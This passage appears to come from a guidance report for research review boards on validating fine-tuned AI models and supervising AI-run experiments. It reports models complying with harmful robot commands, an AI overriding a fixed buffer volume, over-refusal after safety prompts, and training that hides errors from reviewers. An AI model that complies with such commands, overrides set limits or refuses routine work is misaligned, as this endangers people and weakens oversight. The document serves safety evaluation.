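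| Llama 3.2 1B before and after legal training | Harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 10.2% |

Nakao and Takemoto found no consistent loss of safety. They had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another patient's medicine. They could pair 14 medically adapted models with general counterparts. Seven of the 14 violated medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, a difference that chance could easily explain. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models did worse than their counterparts, while the UltraMedical models did better. MedGemma did worse in its small version but better in its large one.

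### Why UltraMedical did badly in one study and well in another

The results reported for UltraMedical seem to contradict each other, and it is unclear whether the two papers tested the same version. Li and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version built from Llama 3.1. Nakao and Takemoto say only that their UltraMedical models were fine-tuned from Llama 3 and 3.1, which may include that version.

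Even if both studies used the same model, they gave it different tasks. It answered in ordinary prose in the medical-question study, while in the robot study it had to pick from 11 robot skills and write commands in a fixed format. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that safety training carries over poorly from conversation to such structured output.

Their results for the Llama family are consistent with that, since all 17 Llama-based models violated medical ethics in more than 60 per cent of cases. Although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled nearly every written question safely, it belongs to a family that complied with most harmful robot commands. Fine-tuning could remove its refusals in conversation, but as a robot controller it refused few harmful commands to begin with.

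A model can also look safer because it has become less competent. If fine-tuning made UltraMedical worse at writing valid commands, the model would carry out fewer harmful ones. Nakao and Takemoto checked whether models carried out harmless instructions, but their main measure counted explicit refusals and would have missed a model that tried to comply but wrote an invalid command. The published figures don't show whether this happened to UltraMedical.

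A board can therefore require applicants to test the model through the same channel it will use in the experiment. For Proposal B, this means testing the channel that sends commands to the robot as well as the chat window, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in chat may still write the command for the robot.

### Why one safety score is not enough

Safety scores for fine-tuned models are unusually unstable. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and other chance details. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 per cent of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Results also varied more when they repeated the test on a single fine-tuned model than when they repeated it on the original model.

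Paramkusham reports a more extreme example from an attempt to preserve safety during training. Three runs of one recipe, again differing only in the seed, produced models that failed to refuse 2, 15 and 69.5 per cent of harmful requests, so a team that trained only once and got the first result would have reported success.

The consequences depend on whether the model changes during the study. The hospital in Proposal A intends to use one fixed model, so it needs to test that model several times but doesn't need to retrain it. The team in Proposal B will retrain every week, and chance will affect the result each time, so a good result in the first week would give the safety office little evidence about the model in the tenth.

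Marking errors can be larger than the effect a team is trying to measure. An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported that one model became much less safe after legal training, failing to refuse 70.2 per cent of harmful requests. The marking program had looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model had started writing them with a curly one. The corrected figure was 10.2 per cent, and reading twenty of the answers would have revealed the error.

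In the study by Li and colleagues, the language model that marked the answers agreed with human markers on 91 per cent of a sample of 200. Disagreement on that scale can't explain a rise from 1.6 to 61.2 per cent, but it makes the smaller rise to 4.8 per cent much less certain. The team also ran each model only once.

The test also needs enough questions to detect a difference between the models. On 1,100 questions, rates of 1.6 and 4.8 per cent mean about 18 unsafe answers from the parent and 53 from the adapted model, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. On 100 questions, the same rates would mean about two unsafe answers and five, a gap that chance could easily produce. An applicant who tests both models on 100 questions and reports "no significant difference" may therefore have missed a threefold increase in unsafe answers.

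### Models that never learned to refuse

Some models don't refuse harmful requests to begin with, so fine-tuning can't weaken their refusals. TinyLlama, the third model in Paramkusham's study, refused none of the 200 harmful requests before adaptation. Its score barely changed afterwards, which an applicant could present as evidence that fine-tuning had done no harm.

Many specialised scientific models are in the same position because they don't hold conversations. A program that predicts the product of a reaction, or proposes molecules that bind to a protein, takes in a structure and returns a structure or a number, with no mechanism for refusing a request. The researchers who used a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules in 2022, mentioned earlier, didn't have to jailbreak it.

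For models like these, which do not refuse requests, the board should ask what else protects people from misuse, rather than what adaptation changed. The safeguards have to be outside the model, such as restricted accounts, a program that screens proposed molecules against a list of prohibited ones, and a person who approves each synthesis. The lack of refusals is not a reason to reject the model. Laboratories have used simple prediction programs for years, and many of these programs would be of no use to someone trying to poison people.

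Teams sometimes combine the two types by letting a language model call a specialised model as a tool. The language model's refusals then guard against misuse of the tool only if every request must go through the language model. If a colleague can open the tool directly, the board should assess the tool as a model without refusals.

### The case against extra caution

Researchers who adapt models can fairly object that the alarming figures come from a few bad cases. One medical adaptation of Llama lost little safety, half of the medical models in the robot study did better than their counterparts, and Paramkusham's average loss was about three points. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found that MedGemma, Google's medical model, refused 99 per cent of unsafe requests from patients without any repair. Treating every adapted model as dangerous would have been wrong in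 all of these cases.

Adaptation can also make a model safer to use. If Proposal B's fine-tuned model knows more chemistry than its parent, it should make fewer dangerous mistakes, and accidents are probably a greater threat to that building than a user who intends to poison someone. Gan and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that specialised models outperform general ones on tests in their field. *JMedEthicBench* provides less support for this, since its medical models scored poorly on the Japanese medical licensing examination as well as on safety, though the language of the examination may partly explain the examination scores. Greater accuracy on reactions at ordinary pressure also may not extend to hydrogenation under pressure.

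Refusals also have drawbacks. An anaesthetist has good reasons to ask how much sedative stops a child's breathing, and a toxicologist has to discuss poisons. If a model refuses to answer, these specialists may switch to one with no safeguards. A tool that only trained staff can use could therefore be better if it refused somewhat less often.

Most of the evidence also concerns small models that anyone can download. Applicants in late 2026 can start from stronger ones, and Nakao and Takemoto found that newer and larger models complied with fewer harmful instructions. They also point out that privacy rules often push hospitals towards models they can run on their own computers. In their tests, the median violation rate was 72.8 per cent for downloadable models and 23.7 per cent for commercial ones. The models a hospital can most easily run itself may therefore need the most checking.

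These objections are good arguments against banning adapted models or moving them all into a higher tier, but not against testing them. Losses range from almost nothing to almost everything, so a board can't simply refuse all adapted models or ignore the question. The description in an application doesn't show how large the loss is, so somebody has to measure it.

### Whether safety can be restored

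Applicants may respond to a bad result by promising to fix the model. The easiest fix is an instruction reminding it to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 models with the highest violation rates, and the average rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, a small version of MedGemma went from refusing 7 per cent of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3 per cent, which made it useless as a hospital assistant.

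A filter, a separate program that blocks harmful questions before they reach the model, works much better. When Li and colleagues put Meta's Llama Guard in front of OpenBioLLM, a medical model, the share of unsafe answers fell from 61.8 to 0.1 per cent. But the filter also blocked 6 or 7 per cent of harmless clinical questions (the paper gives both figures). One of these was about which infusion rates of two common drugs depress breathing in intensive care, and how clinicians can prevent it. This is close to the intended use of the model in Proposal A.

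Filters also vary in effectiveness, and one commercial filter in the same study caught only 46 per cent of the harmful questions. In Proposal B's automated laboratory, the model chooses the next reaction itself, so it can produce a dangerous plan without anyone asking a harmful question. The laboratory would need to screen the model's plans as well as the questions.

The developers of Aloe, a family of medical models, took another approach and included safety examples in the fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues count the Llama version of Aloe as a success because it gave unsafe answers to 23.9 per cent of their questions, compared with 59.7 per cent for the raw Llama model it started from, which had never had safety training. But the safety-trained version of the same Llama model, which the developers could have used instead, gave unsafe answers to only 1.6 per cent. An applicant can make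 a poor result look like an improvement by comparing the adapted model only with a raw model.

Adding safety examples to the training can make a model less safe. Paramkusham mixed data intended to teach safety into the training of the two models that already refused most harmful requests. The share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by a further 9.6 percentage points on average. Most of the examples in that data were helpful answers rather than refusals, so the training probably taught the models to comply. A board that is told safety data was included should therefore ask for test results showing its effect.

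Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, propose repairing an adapted model by changing its weights directly. Each layer of a model represents a request as a list of numbers. In a safety-trained model, harmful requests shift these numbers in a consistent direction that leads to refusal. The researchers measure this direction in the parent model and build it into the adapted model's weights. They change only the part of the weights that is most active on harmful requests, so that the adjustment is strong for those requests and close to zero for ordinary ones.

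In a preliminary experiment on a medical version of Llama 2, the researchers added the direction without confining it. The success rate of one automated attack on the model's refusals fell from 31 to 4 per cent. The success rate of a different attack fell from 18.4 to 10.8 per cent, but in one setting it rose from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. They report that the full method greatly improves refusals across their tests, keeps the model's knowledge of its field and hardly increases refusals of harmless requests.

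This repair is promising because a small team could afford it. But Chhabra and colleagues tested it on adaptations of two older models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, in medicine, law and finance, not in laboratory chemistry or biology. The repair also needs access to the weights and a safety-trained parent, so it can't help a team whose model runs on a company's servers or started from a raw model. It restores only refusals, so it can't give the model in Proposal B knowledge it lacks, such as how quickly a hydrogenation heats up.

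Gan and colleagues do not need a safety-trained parent model, because they take the direction from an unrelated model while the adapted model writes its answer. Their method modestly reduced the share of insecure programs from a coding model, from 18 to 14 per cent. They have not tested it against deliberate attacks.

Their paper also shows that a repair can make a model's answers worse. An earlier repair method mixes another model's choice of words into the output. With one helper model, a mathematics model's accuracy fell from 79.0 to 27.7 per cent. In 84.8 per cent of its wrong outputs, the mathematics model gave the correct answer but kept writing and finished on a different number. A dosing model that did this would show the anaesthetist a correct dose followed by a wrong one. A repaired model therefore needs new tests of its accuracy as well as its refusals.

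### Testing the adapted model beside its parent

The board should treat an adapted model as a new model and ask the applicants to test it alongside the model it was adapted from. The comparison uses five sets of questions, with examples for Proposal B.

| Questions | What they show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | Whether general safety training survived | Requests from a published refusal test |
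| Harmful requests in the field | How easily someone could misuse the model | Requests for prohibited compounds, some of them worded as routine work |
| Hazards in the field | Whether the model foresees accidents | What could go wrong if hydrogen enters the vessel too quickly |
| Cases outside the training data | Whether the model admits ignorance | A pressurised reaction with an essential measurement missing |
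| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Whether the model refuses too much | How to dispose of a catalyst that can ignite in air |

Applicants can take the general requests from existing benchmarks and some of the hazard questions from the open-ended tasks in LabSafety Bench. A specialist has to write the rest, because few published tests cover a particular laboratory's work.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the questions.

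1. Compare the adapted model with the version the team started from. If that version had no safety training, add the nearest version that did.
2. Use the same instructions, tools and output format as the experiment. Include some conversations of several turns, because models that refuse a blunt request may give way later.
3. Run every set at least five times on each model, and report the worst result as well as the average. If the team will retrain during the study, it should also repeat the training with different seeds.
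4. Use several hundred questions in the sets that concern serious harm. A clean record on 300 of them still leaves an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate, by the calculation given earlier.
5. Have a specialist read a sample of the answers from both models, including some that the marking program counted as safe.

The minimum of five runs is a judgement. Fraser and colleagues used five and found substantial variation, so fewer would be hard to defend.

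The board then uses these results to set the study's review tier. If the adapted model makes more dangerous errors about hazards than the original model, or answers "I don't know" less often, the board should class its validation as "weak or none", however well it scored on the field's ordinary questions. If it refuses harmful requests less reliably and could help someone cause serious harm, the study belongs in at least Tier 3, and the team should restrict access until it has repaired and retested the model. If the applicants haven't made the comparison, the board should proceed as if the model had done badly.

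The board has to look at the adapted model's own error rates as well as the difference from its parent, because the parent may itself be unsafe. A robot controller that follows 80 per cent of harmful instructions is unacceptable even if it followed just as many before fine-tuning. A good result can't lower a study's tier by itself, since it doesn't show that the model works in the proposed context of use.

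Some adapted models don't need any of this. If a model's worst mistake would waste an afternoon, and it contains no information that would help a malicious user, the study can stay in Tier 1 with a one-sentence explanation. A model fine-tuned to suggest pigment mixtures for a paint laboratory would probably qualify.

For Proposal A, the board can keep the misuse tests short and concentrate on hazards and ignorance, because only trial staff will use the model and it returns a dose instead of a conversation. The hospital could give the parent and adapted models the same few hundred children's cases, some with a missing weight or a rare diagnosis, and count how often each model warns that it can't suggest a safe dose. If the parent model warns in most of the difficult cases and the adapted model in hardly any, fine-tuning has removed a safeguard, which can't be detected from accuracy scores.

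### The comparison in Proposal B

Proposal B needs the full comparison. The team should run the tests before the safety office discusses the proposal. A process chemist should write the hazard questions, and someone who understands chemical misuse should write the harmful ones.

In a hypothetical case, the parent model refuses 196 of 200 harmful chemistry requests and the adapted model refuses 150. This loss is smaller than UltraMedical's, but the team now has a model that helps with a quarter of such requests and can plan reactions for a real bench. The safety office should limit access to named chemists, log requests, forbid the team from sharing the weights, and have a separate program screen each planned product before the robot receives the plan.

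If the team has the model's weights and a safety-trained parent model, it could try to restore the refusals with the method of Chhabra and colleagues. It would then have to repeat the comparison, because a repair that worked on medical models may fail on this one or make it worse at chemistry.

Weekly retraining is a bigger obstacle because the team would have to repeat the whole comparison for each week's model. It would be simpler to lock the model for the first stage and save the new results for a later version, which would need its own review.

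If the adapted model instead refuses as reliably as its parent, both in conversation and in the commands it writes, the safety office could relax some of the limits on who may use it. The proposal would still be in Tier 4, because the model plans unattended, pressurized reactions and has no record of doing so safely.

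## Expert reviewers and human supervision of the experiment

Before a board votes, it needs experts who can tell whether the application's claims are true. Once the experiment starts, someone has to watch the AI and step in when it goes wrong. The same person should not normally do both, because a supervisor who advised the board to approve an experiment has a reason to believe it is going well.

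### The expertise a board needs

For a study in Tier 3 or 4, the board needs advice on four subjects.

| Subject | What the board needs to know | Who could advise on Proposal A | Who could advise on Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards of the field | What a wrong output would do, and how quickly | A paediatric anaesthetist | A process chemist who has run hydrogenations under pressure |
| The AI method | Whether the tests support the claims, and how the model could change | Someone who has tested language models in medicine | Someone who has tested language models that control equipment |
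| The equipment | What the system can physically do, and what happens when part of it fails | Whoever runs the hospital's drug-ordering system | An engineer who knows the bench |
| Misuse | What a malicious user could gain | Any of the above, in a short written opinion | A chemist who knows which compounds the law restricts, and why |

Hardly anybody knows all four. An AI specialist reading Proposal A would see that every test patient was an adult. But if the applicants told her that the model's doses are usually within 20 per cent of an anaesthetist's, she would not know whether a one-year-old can tolerate the difference. An anaesthetist would know that, but might not think to ask whether the test cases were also in the training data.

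If the two reviewers write separate reports, each may assume that the other has considered whether a busy anaesthetist would notice the mistakes this model tends to make. Answering that question takes both of them, so the board should have them read each other's comments or invite them to the same meeting.

### When to call in an AI specialist

Most studies that use AI don't need a reviewer who specializes in AI. Emory's application form separates conventional machine learning from advanced AI, and only advanced AI goes through AI-specific screening. Huang would then add an expert reviewer in four situations.

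- Participants talk directly to a generative AI that can answer without a fixed script.
- The AI influences diagnosis, treatment, eligibility, safety or other decisions about individual participants.
- The AI can act autonomously, or reach clinical systems or sensitive data, in a way that could affect participants, expose their health information or bypass meaningful human oversight.
- The team will distribute a model trained on identifiable information, and the model may disclose it.

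Proposal A qualifies because the model influences treatment. A silent run of the same model probably would not.

The University of Washington brings specialists in earlier. It generally consults them on studies that test a model away from patient care and on studies that use one in care, though only the second kind is likely to need the full board. This takes more of the specialists' time, but it suits untested tools better because a specialist who reads the plan for a silent run can point out, for example, that it includes too few toddlers before the hospital runs it for six months.

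Neither approach includes a direct check of whether anyone has tested the tool in the proposed context of use. Emory's screening might miss a simple statistical formula fitted to adult doses because it counts as conventional, even though it is as untested on children as a language model. A board could add a fifth situation, in which nobody has adequately validated the tool for this use and an error could cause serious harm. That would also include Proposal B, which Huang's list doesn't cover because he wrote it for research on people.

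### Consultants and their conflicts of interest

At Emory, the AI reviewer provides focused input and the IRB makes the decision. US rules require the same division of roles. Under 45 CFR 46.107, an IRB may invite outside experts to help with a review, but those experts may not vote. Board members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to provide information the board requests. That restriction applies only to members, so a board has to extend it to consultants itself.

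Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid with AI, because the people who know a model best often built it, sell it or hold shares in the company. A competitor's employee has a conflict too. At a university where only three people understand language models well, two may have written papers with the applicant. The board should ask each consultant in writing about payments, shares, recent joint work and any plan to use the tool in their own research. It can still question someone with a conflict, such as the company's engineer, who may know things about the model that nobody else does, and then ask her to leave before it discusses her answers.

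A board that doesn't understand a consultant's advice will probably adopt it anyway, which leaves the decision to the consultant. Narrow questions make this less likely. For Proposal A, the board could ask which of the tests provide any evidence about children aged one to twelve, which error worries the consultant most, and what result from a silent run would make her advise against the trial. A board member should be able to explain the consultant's answers in the minutes without her help.

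A small institution can borrow a reviewer from another university, share a panel with neighbouring colleges or send the study to an independent IRB. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, a summary of an essay in the center's journal, suggests that research institutions may need new posts such as AI-validation specialists. A college that receives two such applications a year can't justify the salary, but it can pay an outside specialist for a few hours. If it can't find one, its board may not know enough to spot a serious problem, so the board should restrict the study until no error could do serious harm, or reject it.

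### Three forms of supervision

Human oversight of a running experiment works only under certain conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists three: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to identify them, and the available intervention must work. The chemist in Proposal B may be able to identify a dangerous plan, but the model writes most of its plans after she has gone home.

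Reviewing the results of an overnight experiment the next morning is not enough, even if there was no accident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch AI agents' errors, and that testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. Someone therefore has to supervise the experiment while it runs, and a board can require one of three arrangements for this.

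The strictest form of supervision is for a person to approve every step. This gives the best chance of preventing harm, but it takes the most time. Suppose the model in Proposal B plans 40 reactions a night and a chemist needs ten minutes to check each plan. She would be reading for six hours and forty minutes without a break, probably skimming by the end. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, says that review is real only if the time available exceeds the time a competent reviewer needs. The EU has a stricter rule for airport screeners, who may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. A board should ask how many approvals one person will give in a shift, and set a maximum.

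A person could instead approve only the irreversible steps, such as heating a sealed vessel, and let the AI weigh powders and search the literature on its own. This lets her concentrate on the steps that matter, provided the list of those steps is right. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), an AI agent for laboratory automation assumed without asking that a balance did not need zeroing. Few people would list weighing the catalyst as irreversible, but in Proposal B a badly zeroed balance could put too much catalyst in every vessel that night.

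In the lightest form of supervision, a person monitors the experiment and can stop it. Monitoring suits slow processes that give visible warnings. It is a poor safeguard when harm happens faster than a person can react, or when stopping the experiment doesn't undo the harm. A chemical reaction can run away before the chemist can shut it down, and an anaesthetist can't remove a drug after injecting it. Monitoring a dangerous experiment therefore only makes sense alongside automatic limits on the equipment.

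Most deployed systems have frequent human checks, although applicants may say that these defeat the purpose of an autonomous system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also gives a reason not to estimate the supervisor's workload from the model's accuracy. Two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their work to reach the same reliability.

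A better display doesn't necessarily make supervisors more accurate. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's list of steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. If an applicant offers a new display as a safeguard, the board should ask how many errors people caught with it.

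For Proposal A, approving every step is practical because the whole trial involves about 200 first doses. Proposal B needs a chemist to approve and attend each reaction, which would move it to Tier 3 but mean that the model runs far fewer reactions than the team hoped.

### Whether a person must authorise every experiment

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) propose that any physical experiment initiated by an AI, and any irreversible intervention, should require explicit, recorded human authorisation. They want institutional review boards (IRBs) and cloud laboratories (which run experiments for remote customers) to adopt this rule as a baseline. They are enthusiastic about AI in science, but admit that nobody has settled what an effective authorisation screen looks like in a working laboratory.

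Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded LabOS, an AI system for laboratories, would leave more to the AI. He told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that people should set objectives and constraints, govern risks and interpret results, while the AI handles routine execution. He compares this to self-driving cars, where people choose the destination but don't need to drive. By the figures he cites, these cars crash 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment. Cong still wants people in charge throughout, and he recommends telling the AI that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval".

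The comparison with cars is a good argument for leaving routine work to a system with a long record on the same roads, but an untested model has no such record. Cong's instruction also works only if the AI follows it, and Jimenez and colleagues consider loosely worded instructions an inadequate safety layer. In the Ginkgo work, GPT-5 overrode a buffer volume that the rules had fixed. A lock that blocks the command until a named person signs is harder to bypass. In Proposal B, the model writes the protocol, so a rule about actions outside the protocol would restrict almost nothing.

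The two positions needn't be far apart, because one authorisation can cover more than one reaction. A chemist could sign for twenty similar reactions within stated limits and leave the pumping and stirring to the robot, as long as the system has a record of running that kind of reaction safely. Without such a record, she should sign for each reaction. Many laboratory scientists would probably accept this. In the interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), their most common objection to using AI was how much work an error could waste when a physical set-up is hard to prepare. One said that surgery before an experiment can take eight hours.

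### What doctors do with wrong advice

All these arrangements depend on the supervisor noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this mainly on doctors, by deliberately giving them bad advice.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians given flawed advice were also less likely to get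 their first-choice diagnosis right, by 18 percentage points after adjustment.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the average, or 28 points for diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

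*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second randomised trial, which tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in the recommendations for three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those of physicians who saw the recommendations alone. This is encouraging, but the remedy would be harder to apply in an untested domain, because there is no benchmark figure to show and the three rating models may be as unreliable in the field as the model they rate.

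Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without having seen its answer. In the simulated consultations of *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57 per cent). Doctors who were not shown the AI's wrong diagnosis still gave it in 19 of 47 cases (40 per cent). The difference could be due to chance, but the 40 per cent suggests that doctors and the AI often go wrong on the same patients, which is a problem for supervision.

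AI advice can also do much more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right ones to wrong ones.

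The citations strongly affected whether physicians kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The model in Proposal A could cite genuine studies of adults beside a dose for a toddler, and an anaesthetist in a hurry might take them as support for the dose.

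The experiment closest to Proposal A had a more hopeful result. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of two treatments and then saw an AI's recommendation, which was unsafe in two of six cases. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, or 92 per cent counting the cases in which they asked a senior colleague for help.

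These doctors had advantages that the anaesthetists in Proposal A might not have. They wrote down their own dose first, had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the doctors look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. The doctors said they would stop 29 per cent of the safe recommendations too.

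With a well-tested tool, the harm from wrong advice can be very small. A randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists adopted an erroneous AI reading, and did worse as a result, in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Because that total includes the many observations in which the AI was right, the figure doesn't show that pathologists are good at resisting wrong advice, and a board can't apply it to a tool whose error rate is unknown.

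### Why an untested field hides errors

A supervisor recognises an error by comparing the AI's output with what she expects. She can do this in Proposal A, because children's sedation is new to the model but not to her. In Proposal B, the pressurised reactions are new to the model and to everyone at the bench, so a dangerous plan may look as reasonable as a safe one. The board should therefore ask whether the supervisor has done this work herself, without the AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies on AI advice, found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice.

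Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied how doctors decide when they have no experience to draw on. They invented a disease and a drug, and told physicians that an AI had sorted the patients into groups with high and low sensitivity to the drug. The sorting was meaningless. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to treat each one, and then learned whether that patient recovered.

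In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, but the 105 physicians gave it to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the right answer was 0, they rated the drug's effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" patients at 68 on average.

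The task was artificial, and the physicians had no other information, so it was reasonable for them to start by trusting the labels. Vinas and colleagues also think that the physicians would have weighed the evidence more seriously if someone had told them the AI was experimental. But the physicians didn't correct their view even after 60 results. A board should not assume that a supervisor will learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. The protocol she works from should state plainly that nobody has tested the tool in this field.

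The way developers train models may make matters worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI safety research done by AI systems, points out that training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people don't notice. Access to the underlying records can help. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites audits of AI-produced research that were correct 53.7 per cent of the time with the manuscript alone, which is close to chance, and 81.5 per cent with the records of how the AI did the work. The chemist in Proposal B should therefore see the raw temperature and pressure readings as well as the model's summary of them.

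### Measuring a supervisor with planted errors

A board can ask applicants to measure directly how well a supervisor catches errors. The applicants take cases with known answers, plant errors in some, and count how many the supervisor finds. Airports test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends the method where natural errors are too rare to study.

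Let *e* be the share of the AI's suggestions that are dangerous and *c* the share of dangerous suggestions that the supervisor catches. The share that gets past her is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

If 1 per cent of suggestions are dangerous and a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate *c* is 0.8, and the share of suggestions that are dangerous and missed is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. This estimate depends on several assumptions.

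- The 1 per cent is right for these patients or materials.
- The planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Absurd doses would make any supervisor look good.
- Real errors don't fall mainly on the cases that she also finds difficult. The simulated consultations suggest that they often do.
- She is as alert in the experiment as in the test. If a fifth of the test cases contain errors and only one real case in a hundred does, she will probably miss more of the real ones, because people get worse at spotting things they rarely see.
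- When she catches an error, she replaces it with something safe.

If any of these assumptions fails, the true figure is likely to be worse than 1 in 500. The estimate is also imprecise because so few errors were planted. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 40 out of 50 runs from about 67 to 89 per cent, so even if all the assumptions hold, the figure could be anywhere from 1 in 300 to 1 in 900.

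The test must count false alarms too, since a supervisor who rejects everything will catch 50 out of 50. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* combines the two counts in a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from sound work:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero. A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound suggestions scores 2.1. One who catches 90 per cent of errors but rejects 40 per cent of sound suggestions scores 1.5. For Proposal A, the board might still prefer the supervisor with the lower score, because a false alarm only means the child gets the anaesthetist's own dose, as in ordinary care.

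Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. People may not have the same blind spot, but the applicants should find out. For Proposal B, they could remove the step that flushes air out of the vessel before the hydrogen goes in. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which describes an organic-chemistry exercise with planted errors, recommends making one change to a verified answer, so that the testers know what the supervisor should find.

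### The test in Proposal A

The hospital could give each of five anaesthetists 50 past children's cases with ten planted errors among them. Some doses might be twice what they should be, belong to the previous child, or lack a warning about another medicine. In a few cases the weight in the record should be wrong, so that the anaesthetist's own calculation is also wrong. The test should run at the pace of a normal morning's list. It should use only past cases, because nobody should plant a dangerous dose in a current patient's case. The anaesthetists may count as research participants, in which case the exercise needs its own approval. Festor and colleagues obtained ethical approval for their study and written consent from the doctors who took part.

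Suppose the five catch 40 of the 50 errors between them. If 1 per cent of the model's suggestions are dangerous, it will make about two dangerous suggestions among 200 children, and on average 0.4 will get past the anaesthetist. The chance that at least one child in the trial receives a dangerous dose is then about one in three. A dangerous dose may not injure the child, because the anaesthetist stays and can support breathing, but few boards would call a one-in-three chance negligible. If the hospital then has the anaesthetists write down their own dose before they see the model's, and they catch 48 of 50 new errors, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

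The total can also hide a weak supervisor. Four anaesthetists might catch nine errors each and the fifth only four, for the same total of 40. Ten errors are too few to judge one person fairly. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport screeners, recommends pooling enough data for statistical analysis and using a large, representative set of planted items. The hospital should test the fifth anaesthetist on more cases before she supervises the model.

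### Who answers for harm

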